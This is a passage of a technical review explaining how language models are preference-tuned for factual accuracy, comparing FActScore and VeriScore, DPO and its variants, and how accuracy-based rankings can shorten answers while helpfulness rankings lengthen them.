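# Combining Factuality and Instruction-Following Signals in Preference Tuning of Language Models

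## Claims, preference pairs and helpfulness scores

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and to answer requests. It takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable. Usually a person or another model ranks the answers by general helpfulness. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, instead preferred the answer with the smaller share of false claims. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that the standard procedure often leads to more false claims, partly because its rewards favor long and detailed answers. They therefore trained on both truth rankings and helpfulness rankings. Both groups used Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, and later methods based on both run on newer models.

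### From a biography to a score

Ranking by truth requires a number for how true an answer is, and a long answer is rarely all true or all false. When Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, examined biographies by ChatGPT, even single sentences mixed supported and unsupported information 40% of the time. Their method, FActScore, therefore scores atomic claims: single checkable statements extracted from the longer answer. (They write "atomic facts", which is a little awkward, since many of them are false.)

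Suppose a model, asked for a biography, produces this:

> Yo-Yo Ma (born 1951 in Paris) is a cellist who studied at Juilliard and Harvard. His playing is warm and comforting.

The wrong birth year comes from an example in Tian and colleagues; the rest of the biography is invented for illustration. To compute FActScore, a language model first breaks the text into claims, here six of them: the birth year, the birthplace, the profession, Juilliard, Harvard and the blanket. A search program then retrieves passages relevant to each claim from a chosen knowledge source, normally Wikipedia. A second language model reads the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?", and the verdict is whichever word the model gives the higher probability. Wikipedia gives 1955 as the birth year, so that claim fails. The claim about the blanket also fails, because the passages don't support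 it. The other four claims pass, so the biography's factual precision is 4/6, or 67%.

In symbols, for an answer $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines are excluded, so declining does not lower the score. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, the source does not contradict itself, and every claim has equal weight. A wrong birth year therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong profession.

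Human checkers gave InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI scores of 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%, at about $4 per biography. For each system, the best automatic estimator came within two points of the human score. These scores are averages, so accepting a false claim can offset rejecting a true one. Min and colleagues warn that the estimator is less reliable on individual judgments. This matters more for training than for leaderboards, because a preference pair compares two individual answers, which leaves far fewer errors to average out.

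The blanket shows a different weakness, because it is a figure of speech and still lowered the biography's score by a sixth. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduces a metric designed around this problem. VeriScore differs from FActScore in what it extracts, where it looks for evidence and how it calculates the score.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. The extracting model also reads neighboring sentences, so it can turn "He studied at Juilliard" into a claim about Yo-Yo Ma. Each claim is then used as a Google query, and a language model checks the claim against up to ten search results. On the biography above, VeriScore would probably find four claims, because "born in 1951 in Paris" describes one event. That whole claim fails because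 every part of a claim needs support, so the precision is 3/4, or 75%. The two tools would therefore score the same text at 67% and 75% without disagreeing about any fact, so neither their scores nor their claim counts are comparable.

An "unsupported" claim is also not necessarily false. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The checkers found support for 176, a contradiction for 9, and inconclusive evidence for the other 135. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so most of the claims it counts against a model are ones that the search results neither support nor contradict.

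Finally, VeriScore tries to penalize answers that are accurate because they contain almost nothing. FActScore has no such penalty, and Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she came to the throne. VeriScore adds a recall term. If $S$ is the number of supported claims, $P$ the precision, and $K$ the number of claims that a full answer should contain (in practice the median over all the answers in that subject area), then

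$$R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With $K = 8$, the biography has $P = 0.75$ and $R = 0.375$, so it scores 0.50. An answer consisting only of "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist" has perfect precision but a recall of 1/8, so it scores 0.22.

VeriScore remains in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) built a faster metric from it, citing its wider range of subjects, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as the underlying model. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) call the recall term's $K$ semi-arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead. That seems more transparent, since a reader can see whether precision rose because the answer had fewer errors or because it was shorter.

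### Training on pairs

Before preference tuning, a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to reproduce those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as teaching the format of question and answer. SFT provides only examples to imitate, with no way to mark an answer as one to avoid.

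A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In a factuality pair, the preferred answer scores higher on factual precision or a similar measure of truth, while in an instruction-following pair it better serves the request.

The older way to use such pairs was to train a separate reward model on them, and then to run reinforcement learning against that reward model's scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, needs only the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen copy of the starting point called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as SFT left it. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

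$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability a model gives answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio measures how much an answer's probability has changed since training began. The bracket is the preferred answer's change minus the rejected answer's.

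The numbers in this example are invented. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so negative values in the tens are normal for a short text.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −60 | −58 |
| Log-probability, model in training | −57 | −62 |
| Shift | +3 | −4 |

The reference model slightly favored the wrong answer. At the first step of training, the two models are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. At the point in training shown in the table, the bracket is $3 - (-4) = 7$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.7) = 0.40$. The pair still influences the model's training, but less than it did at the first step.

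Now set $\beta$ to 0.5. The same shifts give $-\log\sigma(3.5) = 0.03$, and the pair has almost nothing left to teach. So a large $\beta$ satisfies the loss after a small movement and keeps the model close to the reference, while a small $\beta$ lets it travel further. (This can look backwards at first. In the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss, $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.)

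Two properties of this loss matter for factuality. First, it depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers. If the preferred answer had fallen by 2 and the rejected answer by 9, the bracket would still be 7 and the loss still 0.40, although both answers had become less probable. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, and that the freed probability may go to kinds of answers that appear nowhere in the training pairs. Second, the formula has no term for truth or helpfulness. The ranking criterion only determines which answer is preferred and which is rejected, so the size of the difference in their scores doesn't affect the loss. A pair with precision scores of 95% and 40% enters the loss in the same way as a pair with 81% and 80%.

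DPO normally trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. Online reinforcement learning instead scores new answers that the current model writes during training. Lambert reports that online methods perform slightly better in controlled comparisons but require a much more complicated setup.

### Length, detail, relevance and win rate

Precision alone is a poor measure of an answer's quality, so studies also report other measures, such as length and detail. Length is the number of words, tokens or characters in the answer, whether or not the content is true. Detail is the number of supported claims. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model can lengthen an answer by making things up, which adds no detail. Answers with similar precision can also differ in detail. Among the models that Min and colleagues tested, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both had a precision of around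 40%, but Alpaca averaged 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46, which is roughly 7 supported claims for Alpaca and 18 for Vicuna.

Relevance is how well an answer addresses the question. Tian and colleagues measured it on medical questions by asking GPT-3.5 whether each claim was relevant. Chen and colleagues included it in an overall comparison between two answers.

To see how far these measures can diverge, take the question "What is Ada Lovelace famous for?" and two invented answers.

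> **A.** Ada Lovelace owes her fame to her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. They include a method for computing Bernoulli numbers by machine, which many people call the first computer program. She later built a working model of the engine.

> **B.** Ada Lovelace was a mathematician from London. London is the capital of England. It lies on the Thames. It hosted the Olympic Games in 1908, 1948 and 2012.

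The last sentence of A is false. Everything in B is true.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 41 words | 28 words |
| Atomic claims | 5 | 7 |
| Detail | 4 | 7 |
| Factual precision | 80% | 100% |
| Relevance | Answers the question | Mostly about London |

B is shorter, more detailed and more accurate, but useless. The example is only slightly exaggerated. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

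A judge of helpfulness would almost certainly pick A. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to another model's. The judge is usually also a language model and has its own biases, including a bias toward long answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has 805 instructions. For each one, its judge gives a probability of preferring the tested model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the same paper, also introduced a version that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

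A win rate can be interpreted only if the comparison model is known. Any model scores 50% against itself. According to *alpaca eval*, the documentation of the AlpacaEval benchmark's software, GPT-4 scores 95.3% on the original leaderboard, where the opponent is text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. On the later leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues analyze, GPT-4 scores 23.6% because the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, though the judge also changed. Win rates in factuality research also depend on the opponent. Lin and colleagues compare their models with two of their own baselines, one trained with SFT alone and one with SFT followed by ordinary DPO. Chen and colleagues compare theirs with the model from which their training started. A win rate of 52% from one group and 54% from the other would therefore not show which method is better.

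Suppose answers A and B both came from a model in training. B would be preferred in a factuality pair, but A would be preferred in an instruction-following pair. Factuality-only tuning uses only the first ranking. Tian and colleagues, who introduced it for long answers, left open how best to combine it with the usual preference rewards. Joint tuning uses both rankings, so it has to resolve the conflict between them. How does adding the instruction-following signal to factuality tuning change the length of the answers, the number of correct facts they contain, and how often a judge prefers them?

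## Tuning on factuality alone

Tuning on factuality pairs alone provides a baseline for judging what an instruction-following signal adds. Tian and colleagues tested this kind of tuning with 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks, writing short biographies and answering medical questions.

### From sampled answers to training pairs

The method needs prompts but no human labels. The training set covered 296 people and 150 medical conditions, with six questions about each condition (for example, "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?"). Llama-1-7B, a predecessor of Llama-2, wrote ten biographies of each person and six answers to each question. The sampling was random, so the biographies of each person differed in what they mentioned and what they got wrong.

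GPT-3.5 then split every answer into atomic claims, which Tian and colleagues scored in two alternative ways. Reference scoring uses FActScore, in which a small model checks each claim against Wikipedia and the answer's score is its factual precision.

Confidence scoring needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" becomes "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?" Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times, and a simple program groups the answers that match. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the biography's score is the average over its claims.

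The score depends only on the question behind the claim, not on the answer the biography gave. Suppose the biography gave 1951, but 14 of the 20 answers are 1955 and the other 6 are 1953. The claim still scores 14/20 = 0.7, even though none of the 20 answers matches it. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Tian and colleagues explain that they treat a biography as a series of queries to the model's knowledge, and want training to favor queries that the model tends to get right. Confidence scoring therefore mainly teaches a model which subjects to bring up. The conference version also adds a variant that sums the squares of the group shares, here 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. For a well-calibrated model, this is the chance that a freshly sampled answer is correct.

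The last step is to form the pairs. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and in each one the higher-scoring biography becomes the preferred answer. Pairs with exactly tied scores are dropped. This gives up to 13,320 pairs for the biographies and 13,500 for the medical questions. Before DPO, the model goes through SFT on all the sampled answers. This SFT model is the baseline for the results.

### More accurate, but not always more informative

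These 2023 results for Llama-2 are averages per answer. For the medical questions, a supported claim also had to be relevant to the question.

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | | |
| SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% |
| Reference-scored tuning | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% |
| Confidence-scored tuning | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% |
| **Medical questions** | | | |
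| SFT only | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Reference-scored tuning | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Confidence-scored tuning | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |

Reference-scored and confidence-scored tuning reached similar precision on biographies but changed the number of supported claims in opposite directions. Reference-scored tuning removed about three unsupported claims per biography and added almost five supported ones. The total barely changed (17.4 before, 19.1 after), so the model seems mostly to have replaced unsupported claims with supported ones. Confidence-scored tuning also removed about three unsupported claims, but it lost roughly one supported claim as well, so all of its gain in precision came from leaving claims out. With Llama-1, the loss was larger, as supported claims fell from 13.78 to 10.59.

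The conference version of Tian and colleagues' paper tested biographies of 125 people instead of 59, and its numbers differ somewhat. The pattern on Llama-2 biographies was the same, with SFT producing 13.47 supported and 6.49 unsupported claims, reference-scored tuning 19.32 and 2.76, and confidence-scored tuning 11.74 and 3.51. On medical questions, however, confidence-scored tuning raised the number of supported claims from 10.68 to 12.94, whereas the earlier version found a slight drop.

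Both versions also include a run that starts from Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. In the 2023 version, reference-scored tuning changed its biographies from 19.03 supported and 6.41 unsupported claims to 19.94 and 4.06. In the 2024 conference version, the change was from 21.41 and 6.30 to 20.02 and 4.38. Unsupported claims fell both times, while supported claims rose slightly in the 2023 version and fell slightly in the 2024 version. On medical questions, supported claims fell slightly in the 2023 version (9.63 to 9.38) and rose in the 2024 version (9.61 to 11.94). Differences of a claim or two per answer are probably too small to interpret here.

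Tian and colleagues come closest to using both signals in their chat experiment, which applies the helpfulness signal first and then the factuality signal. They measure only the accuracy of the result, so how best to combine the two signals remains an open question.

### Checking the checker, and the prose

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the training pairs and to grade the finished models, so a model could have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes without becoming more accurate. To test for this, they hired people to count the facts and errors in the Llama-1 models' answers, checking each answer against a Wikipedia article the researchers had chosen.

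| | SFT only | Reference-scored tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, human count | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26 points |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25 points |
| Medical questions, human count | 66.2% | 83.8% | 18 points |
| Medical questions, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27 points |

The improvement is therefore real, but on medical questions people found only about two thirds of the gain that FActScore measured. GPT-4's error counts also closely tracked FActScore's.

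Tuning also changed the writing style. GPT-4 rated the reference-scored model's answers as less conversational than the SFT model's in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. Tian and colleagues describe the tuned answers as somewhat terser, with simpler sentences and fewer casual phrases. In one of their samples, a biography of the businessman Mukesh Ambani, the SFT version begins with his birth and proceeds roughly in order, but wrongly says he was born in Mumbai. The tuned version gives the correct birthplace, Aden, but only in its third sentence, after his company and his net worth.

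For the conference version, Tian and colleagues replaced this test with a fluency test. GPT-4 rated the reference-scored model more fluent than the SFT model on only 33 of 100 samples, compared with 75 of 100 for the confidence-scored model. The tuning that added the most supported claims therefore produced the less fluent text of the two. FActScore cannot measure this difference in fluency because it evaluates each claim separately.

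### Why better answers made worse training data

A model wrote all of Tian and colleagues' training answers from memory. In a pilot study before building their joint method, Lin and colleagues trained on more accurate answers instead, and the results were surprisingly bad.

They had the pretrained Llama-2 7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people, with five examples in the prompt. From these they made factuality pairs much as Tian and colleagues had, comparing all 45 combinations of each person's biographies by FActScore and dropping ties. For a second set of pairs, they gave the same model passages retrieved from Wikipedia and used a biography written with the passages as the preferred answer and one written from memory as the rejected answer. They then tested the tuned models on 183 other people.

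| Llama-2 7B | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Pretrained, with retrieved passages | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| SFT on retrieval-assisted biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO on its own samples | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO with retrieval-assisted answers preferred | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

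(Precision is much lower throughout than in Tian and colleagues' tests, probably because they chose well-known people and Lin and colleagues also included obscure ones.)

Training on preference pairs from the model's own samples helped a little, producing two more supported claims and one fewer unsupported claim than SFT. Training toward retrieval-assisted answers cut precision to 23.5%, even though those answers were far more accurate than anything the model wrote from memory.

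Lin and colleagues attribute this result to knowledge in these answers that was unfamiliar to the model. For example, a retrieved passage might name a minor politician's secondary school, a fact the pretrained model never learned, and the preferred biography might repeat it. DPO makes that sentence more probable, but it also teaches the model to name a school when it writes about other politicians. Without a passage to copy from, the model invents one. The counts fit this explanation. The model trained on retrieval-assisted answers made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 35 after SFT on biographies written from memory, and it had fewer supported claims than before.

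Lin and colleagues call this explanation likely, and the pilot does not rule out others. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw the same failure in *Mask-DPO* with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the preferred answers came from prompts that included a reference document, the share of sentences that their checker accepted fell from 49.2% to 39.4%, and the tuned model wrote more than twice as many sentences. They suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the failure. If they are right, the preferred and rejected answers differ in many ways besides accuracy, and DPO learns all of those differences.

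In another of their experiments, which gives this some support, a different model, InternLM2-7B, generated both answers in each pair. If unfamiliar knowledge were the whole problem, these pairs should also have done harm, since InternLM2 presumably learned some facts that Llama did not. Instead the score rose to 59.4%, though pairs from Llama's own samples raised it much further, to 77.5%. The result is not decisive, because two models of similar size probably learned many of the same facts. On either account, it is better to draw both answers from the model being trained, under the same conditions.

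### Aiming at sentences and single claims

Even a pair drawn from the model's own samples is a crude signal. If the biography with the wrong birth year for Yo-Yo Ma is preferred to one with more errors, DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred text, including the wrong year. It also lowers the probability of every true sentence in the rejected biography.

Mask-DPO, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, removes those two effects. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so it is easy to drop some of the terms. A checker labels each sentence $s_i$, and the method keeps only the accepted sentences of the preferred answer and only the faulty sentences of the rejected one:

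$$M_w = \sum_{s_i \text{ accepted}} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{s_j \text{ faulty}} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}$$

Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the sentences before $s_i$. The first sum runs over the preferred answer and the second over the rejected answer. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta M_w - \beta M_l)$, which is the DPO loss with $M_w$ and $M_l$ in place of the two log-ratios.

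Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of about 8,000 questions and paired the best with the worst. Across their 177 test questions, the model tuned without the mask wrote 447 accepted and 206 faulty sentences, while the model tuned with it wrote 548 accepted and 161 faulty ones. So on this measure, the mask reduced errors and preserved detail.

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) add much smaller preference pairs to the ordinary factuality pairs, a method they call atomic preference tuning. They take a single claim from a training biography and ask the model several times whether it is true. If the model's verdicts are all right or all wrong, they discard the claim. If its verdicts vary, they use one correct and one incorrect verdict as a new preference pair. They add about 2,000 of these to roughly 2,700 ordinary pairs.

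A third line of work improves the score used to rank answers. Confidence scoring requires the model to produce the same fact repeatedly, but in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) only require it to recognize one. The model reads a claim rewritten as a question and a proposed answer, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". The models were overconfident at this before further training, so Zhang and colleagues first trained them to judge answers, using tens of thousands of questions with known solutions, and then used their judgments to build pairs for DPO.

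### Whether supported claims rose or fell

All three groups tested their models on biographies and scored them with FActScore. The changes below are per answer, from the starting model to the tuned one. The groups used different biography subjects and prompts, so only comparisons within a group are reliable.

| Starting model | Tuning | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mask-DPO | 16.83 → 12.16 | 31.57 → 15.24 |
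| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Reference-scored DPO | 16.83 → 15.93 | 31.57 → 23.97 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Reference-scored DPO | 27.41 → 29.23 | 6.02 → 4.30 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | The same plus single-claim pairs | 27.41 → 28.23 | 6.02 → 3.86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reference-scored DPO | 33.86 → 35.77 | 5.43 → 3.20 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The same plus single-claim pairs | 33.86 → 35.16 | 5.43 → 3.64 |
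| Llama-1-7B | Self-evaluation, untrained judge | 7.70 → 6.21 | 16.92 → 13.19 |
| Llama-1-7B | Self-evaluation, trained judge | 7.70 → 8.54 | 16.92 → 13.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | Self-evaluation, untrained judge | 8.84 → 8.46 | 12.65 → 11.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | Self-evaluation, trained judge | 8.84 → 12.12 | 12.65 → 14.44 |

Mask-DPO loses the most detail. Its main result on biographies is a rise in precision from 30.3% to 39.4%, which Gu and colleagues describe as close to the 40.5% of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But the larger model makes 23.58 supported claims per biography, almost twice as many as the tuned model. Mask-DPO halved the number of errors but also removed more than a quarter of the supported claims.

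Biographies were a new task for that model, which was trained on other kinds of questions. On questions like those in training, the number of sentences accepted by Gu and colleagues' own checker rose from 461 to 548 after tuning, while the number of supported claims measured by FActScore barely changed (5.95 before, 5.90 after). Part of the discrepancy may arise because the checker accepts sentences that contain no facts, so a sentence like "Here are some key points" could raise the count. Gu and colleagues also used the checker to build the training pairs, which is a reason to trust FActScore more here.

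Self-evaluation with a trained judge had the opposite problem on Llama-2. It added more than three supported claims per biography, but also almost two unsupported ones. Precision still improved, from 40.5% to 46.5%. Zhang and colleagues also reran Tian and colleagues' confidence scoring on Llama-2, which raised both counts, to 12.64 supported and 16.16 unsupported claims. Both had fallen on biographies in Tian and colleagues' own tests of the non-chat Llama-2, so a scoring method's effect on detail evidently depends on the setup. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their much smaller set of training prompts may explain the discrepancy.

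Yuan and colleagues report the cleanest gains, with more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones in every row of their results. Their test was also the easiest. It used biographies of 44 very popular people, on whom the starting models already had a precision of 82% and 86%. The single-claim pairs did not add detail compared with plain DPO, which produced slightly more supported claims on both models.

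The starting model's lack of knowledge about its subjects does not consistently explain why tuning removes detail. The results from Mask-DPO and Yuan and colleagues fit that explanation, but the others do not. Lin and colleagues' pilot and the Llama-2 model in Zhang and colleagues both started at around 40% precision and gained supported claims.

### Other tasks, and the missing test of helpfulness

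Tuning a model to write more accurate biographies may make it worse at other tasks. Tian and colleagues tested one case by training Llama-2-Chat on biographies and evaluating it on medical questions, then doing the reverse. Neither model got worse at the task it wasn't trained on. Medical answers gained about two supported claims with almost no change in errors, and biographies lost about one unsupported claim.

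Yuan and colleagues tested a wider range of questions and found further problems. After plain DPO on biographies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did slightly better on open-ended factual questions but fell from 74.3% to 70.2% on short questions about particular people. On questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize), its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 56.0%. Adding the single-claim pairs raised this only to 67.3%. Llama-2-7B-Chat, by contrast, improved on the false-premise questions, from a low 23.0% to 36.2%.

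Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that tuning barely changes how the model behaves outside biographies. Their evidence is that tuning altered less than a third as many token choices on open-ended questions as on biographies. This seems inconsistent with a fall of 27 points, which is a large change in behavior. However, they measured token choices on Llama-2, and the fall happened on Llama-3, so the explanation may hold for only one of the models.

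All of these tests measure factual accuracy. None of the studies measured general helpfulness as a win rate for the tuned model against its starting model on everyday requests. Tian and colleagues measured relevance, tone and fluency. Yuan and colleagues leave the effect on other abilities to future work. Gu and colleagues ran five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, with mixed results. One mathematics score fell from 52.7 to 47.7, while the science score rose from 26.8 to 31.8. They also report that the tuned answers are more predictable to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and take this as a sign of quality, although predictable text can be useless.

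Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers for helpfulness, and their method did better than the alternatives. But the answers were all biographies, and the alternatives were other models tuned for factuality, so the method could still have made the model less helpful than it was before tuning.

Lin and colleagues raise the same objection to Tian and colleagues' work. Lin and colleagues' own biography pilot has the same gap, but their experiments with the full joint method include a win rate on general instructions. A later test of factuality-only DPO by Chen and colleagues also includes one.

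## Why ranking by accuracy can shorten answers

A model can raise its factual precision by replacing false claims with true ones, or by leaving out the claims it would probably get wrong. Tian and colleagues saw both in biographies generated by Llama-2. Leaving claims out is easier because it requires no new knowledge. Chen and colleagues point out that writing one correct fact is far easier than writing fifty without an error.

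### What precision rewards

Suppose a model could make 20 claims in reply to a question, ten that are each 95% likely to be true and ten that are each 55% likely. The long answer includes all 20, and the short answer includes only the ten more likely ones.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 20 |
| Expected supported claims | 9.5 | 15 |
| Expected factual precision | 0.95 | 0.75 |
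| Expected recall at K = 20 | 0.475 | 0.75 |
| F1 at K = 20 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Leaving out the ten shaky claims removes more expected correct facts (5.5) than expected errors (4.5), yet it raises precision by 20 points. Dropping any claim that is less reliable than the rest of the answer raises precision, so ranking by precision alone favors an answer containing only the claim the model is surest of.

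VeriScore's F1, with K = 20 supported claims as the standard for a full answer, ranks the long answer first. But it has a bias of its own. For $S$ supported claims out of $T$, with $S$ no larger than $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being true exceeds $S/(T+K)$, which is half the current score. For the short answer this threshold is 9.5/30, or 32%, so a model could gain by adding claims that are probably false. The ranking also depends on $K$, so choosing $K$ means choosing how much detail an answer should have. At $K = 10$ the short answer scores 0.95 and the long one 0.86, but the long one ranks higher once $K$ exceeds about 12.

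These are averages, whereas a preference pair compares two particular answers. If both answers contain the same ten safe claims, and each claim is true or false independently of the others, the short answer has the higher precision in 98% of pairs. With F1 at K = 20, which some later methods use to rank training answers, the long answer would score higher in about 90% of pairs. Real samples don't fit these assumptions exactly, but ranking by precision can come close to ranking by length, with shorter answers first, even if nobody intended it.

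### How DPO turns a small gap into a large one

The DPO loss has no term for length, but training on it changes any property that separates preferred from rejected answers. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proved this for a simplified model in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and its number of true claims. At the first step of training, every pair has the same influence, so the weights $\theta$ move in proportion to the average difference in the features $\phi$:

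$$\text{first step} \;\propto\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

If the preferred answers are 60 words shorter on average, the first training step already makes short answers more probable, and later steps generally do not undo this. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not undo it either, because the new pairs would have the same length difference.

In real training, even a small difference in length between preferred and rejected answers can make a model's answers much longer. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences about dialogue and about summaries of Reddit posts. On average, the preferred answers were 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries. DPO produced answers about twice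 as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from its starting point, gave longer answers.

Park and colleagues traced this to answers outside the training data. DPO implicitly scores each answer by how much it has raised the answer's log-probability, multiplied by $\beta$. This score had little or no relation to length on the training answers, so checking it there would have missed the problem. On the tuned model's own answers, length explained 30–46% of the score's variation.

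Within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data, the answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The win rate peaked at that point, and further training made the answers longer without raising the win rate.

Park and colleagues' remedy adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. In the earlier DPO example, the quantity inside the sigmoid was 0.7 and the loss was 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a preferred answer that is 20 tokens longer raises the quantity to 0.9 and lowers the loss to 0.34, so the pair has less influence. A preferred answer that is 20 tokens shorter lowers the quantity to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.47, so the pair has more influence. The added term kept answers close to the SFT model's length without a significant change in win rate.

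All of these answers grew longer. In factuality pairs, the preferred answer may usually be the shorter one. If so, the same correction would make the shortening worse, because it gives those pairs extra influence. The sign of $\alpha$ would have to change to counter the shortening, which Park and colleagues did not test.

### Helpfulness rankings pull the other way

In ordinary preference data, the longer answer usually wins. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a collection of about 10,500 comparisons judged by 227 people. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the judges chose the longer one about 73% of the time. After DPO on these judgments, the average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 310 to 378 for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect therefore also occurs in newer models than the one Park and colleagues used.

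Training on a language model's rankings can make answers longer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares asking GPT-4o which answer is better with simply preferring the answer from the larger model. Training on GPT-4o's choices led to answers about 200 characters longer.

Part of this preference for length is reasonable. In the worked example, the long answer has 5.5 more correct facts, and someone who wants a full account might accept a few more errors to get them. But a rater who does not check the claims cannot take the errors into account, and sees only that one answer makes 20 points and the other makes 10.

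When a training set mixes factuality pairs with instruction-following pairs, the first training step follows the average over all pairs, so their opposing effects on answer length can partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the number of pairs of each kind and how much the two answers in each pair differ in length.

### Keeping only pairs of similar length

Another precaution is to discard pairs in which the two lengths differ much. Chen and colleagues did this before running DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled ten answers to each question, scored them with VeriScore, and considered only pairs that met two conditions:

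$$P_w - P_l > 0.1, \qquad \left|1-\frac{\ell_w}{\ell_l}\right| \le 0.1$$

Here $P$ is factual precision and $\ell$ is length. For each question, the qualifying pair with the largest gap in precision was kept, and questions with no qualifying pair were dropped. About 4,000 questions yielded 3,700 pairs, so the filter removed few questions.

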